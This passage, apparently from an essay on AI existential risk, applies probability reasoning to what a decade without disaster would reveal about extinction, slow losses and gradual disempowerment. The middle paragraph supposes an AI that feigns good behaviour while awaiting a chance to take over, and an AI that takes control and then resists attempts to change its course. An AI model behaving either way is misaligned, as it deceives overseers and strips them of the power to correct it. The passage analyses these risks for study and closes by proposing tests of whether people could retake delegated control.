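| Most value lost | 26% | 26.4% |
| Going well | 60% | 67.6% |

His estimate of the chance of extinction falls by almost nine tenths, but his estimate of the chance of losing most value rises slightly. The ten years mainly ruled out outcomes other than the slower losses, and some of the probability of those outcomes moves to the slower losses.

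Survival is also evidence that people are handling AI well, if the same weaknesses cause both fast and slow disasters. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that people are equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and that the chance of an early disaster is 2% if they are careful and 20% if they are careless. After ten years without one, the chance that they are careful rises from 50% to 55%. If the chance of losing most value after that is 15% with careful people and 37% with careless people, the overall chance is about 25%. It would be 26% if we ignored the evidence from survival. Before the ten years, the chance of this later loss was only about 22%, because an early disaster might have come first, so survival still raises it. Ten years without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of care if carelessness almost always led to an early disaster.

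The ten years would be weaker evidence if AI systems had never had a real opportunity to take over, because a system waiting for a better chance could behave as well as one that doesn't seek power. Growiec and Prettner also describe AI that takes control with good goals and causes a disaster later. For example, it might pursue rapid growth that damages the climate, then resist attempts to change course. When they set every probability to 50% as an illustration, half of the takeovers by initially well-aligned AI end in doom, although people living through the early years might see only rising wealth.

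To learn about gradual disempowerment, people would need to check whether they could still take back what they had handed over to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count delegation as disempowerment if people keep the practical ability to challenge decisions, change a system's objectives and replace it. A tax office could test this by running without its AI for a month. If its staff could still collect taxes, and ministers could still change the rules the AI followed, that would be evidence against a permanent loss of control. If nobody dared to run such a test, ten years of survival would be only weak evidence that people had kept control.
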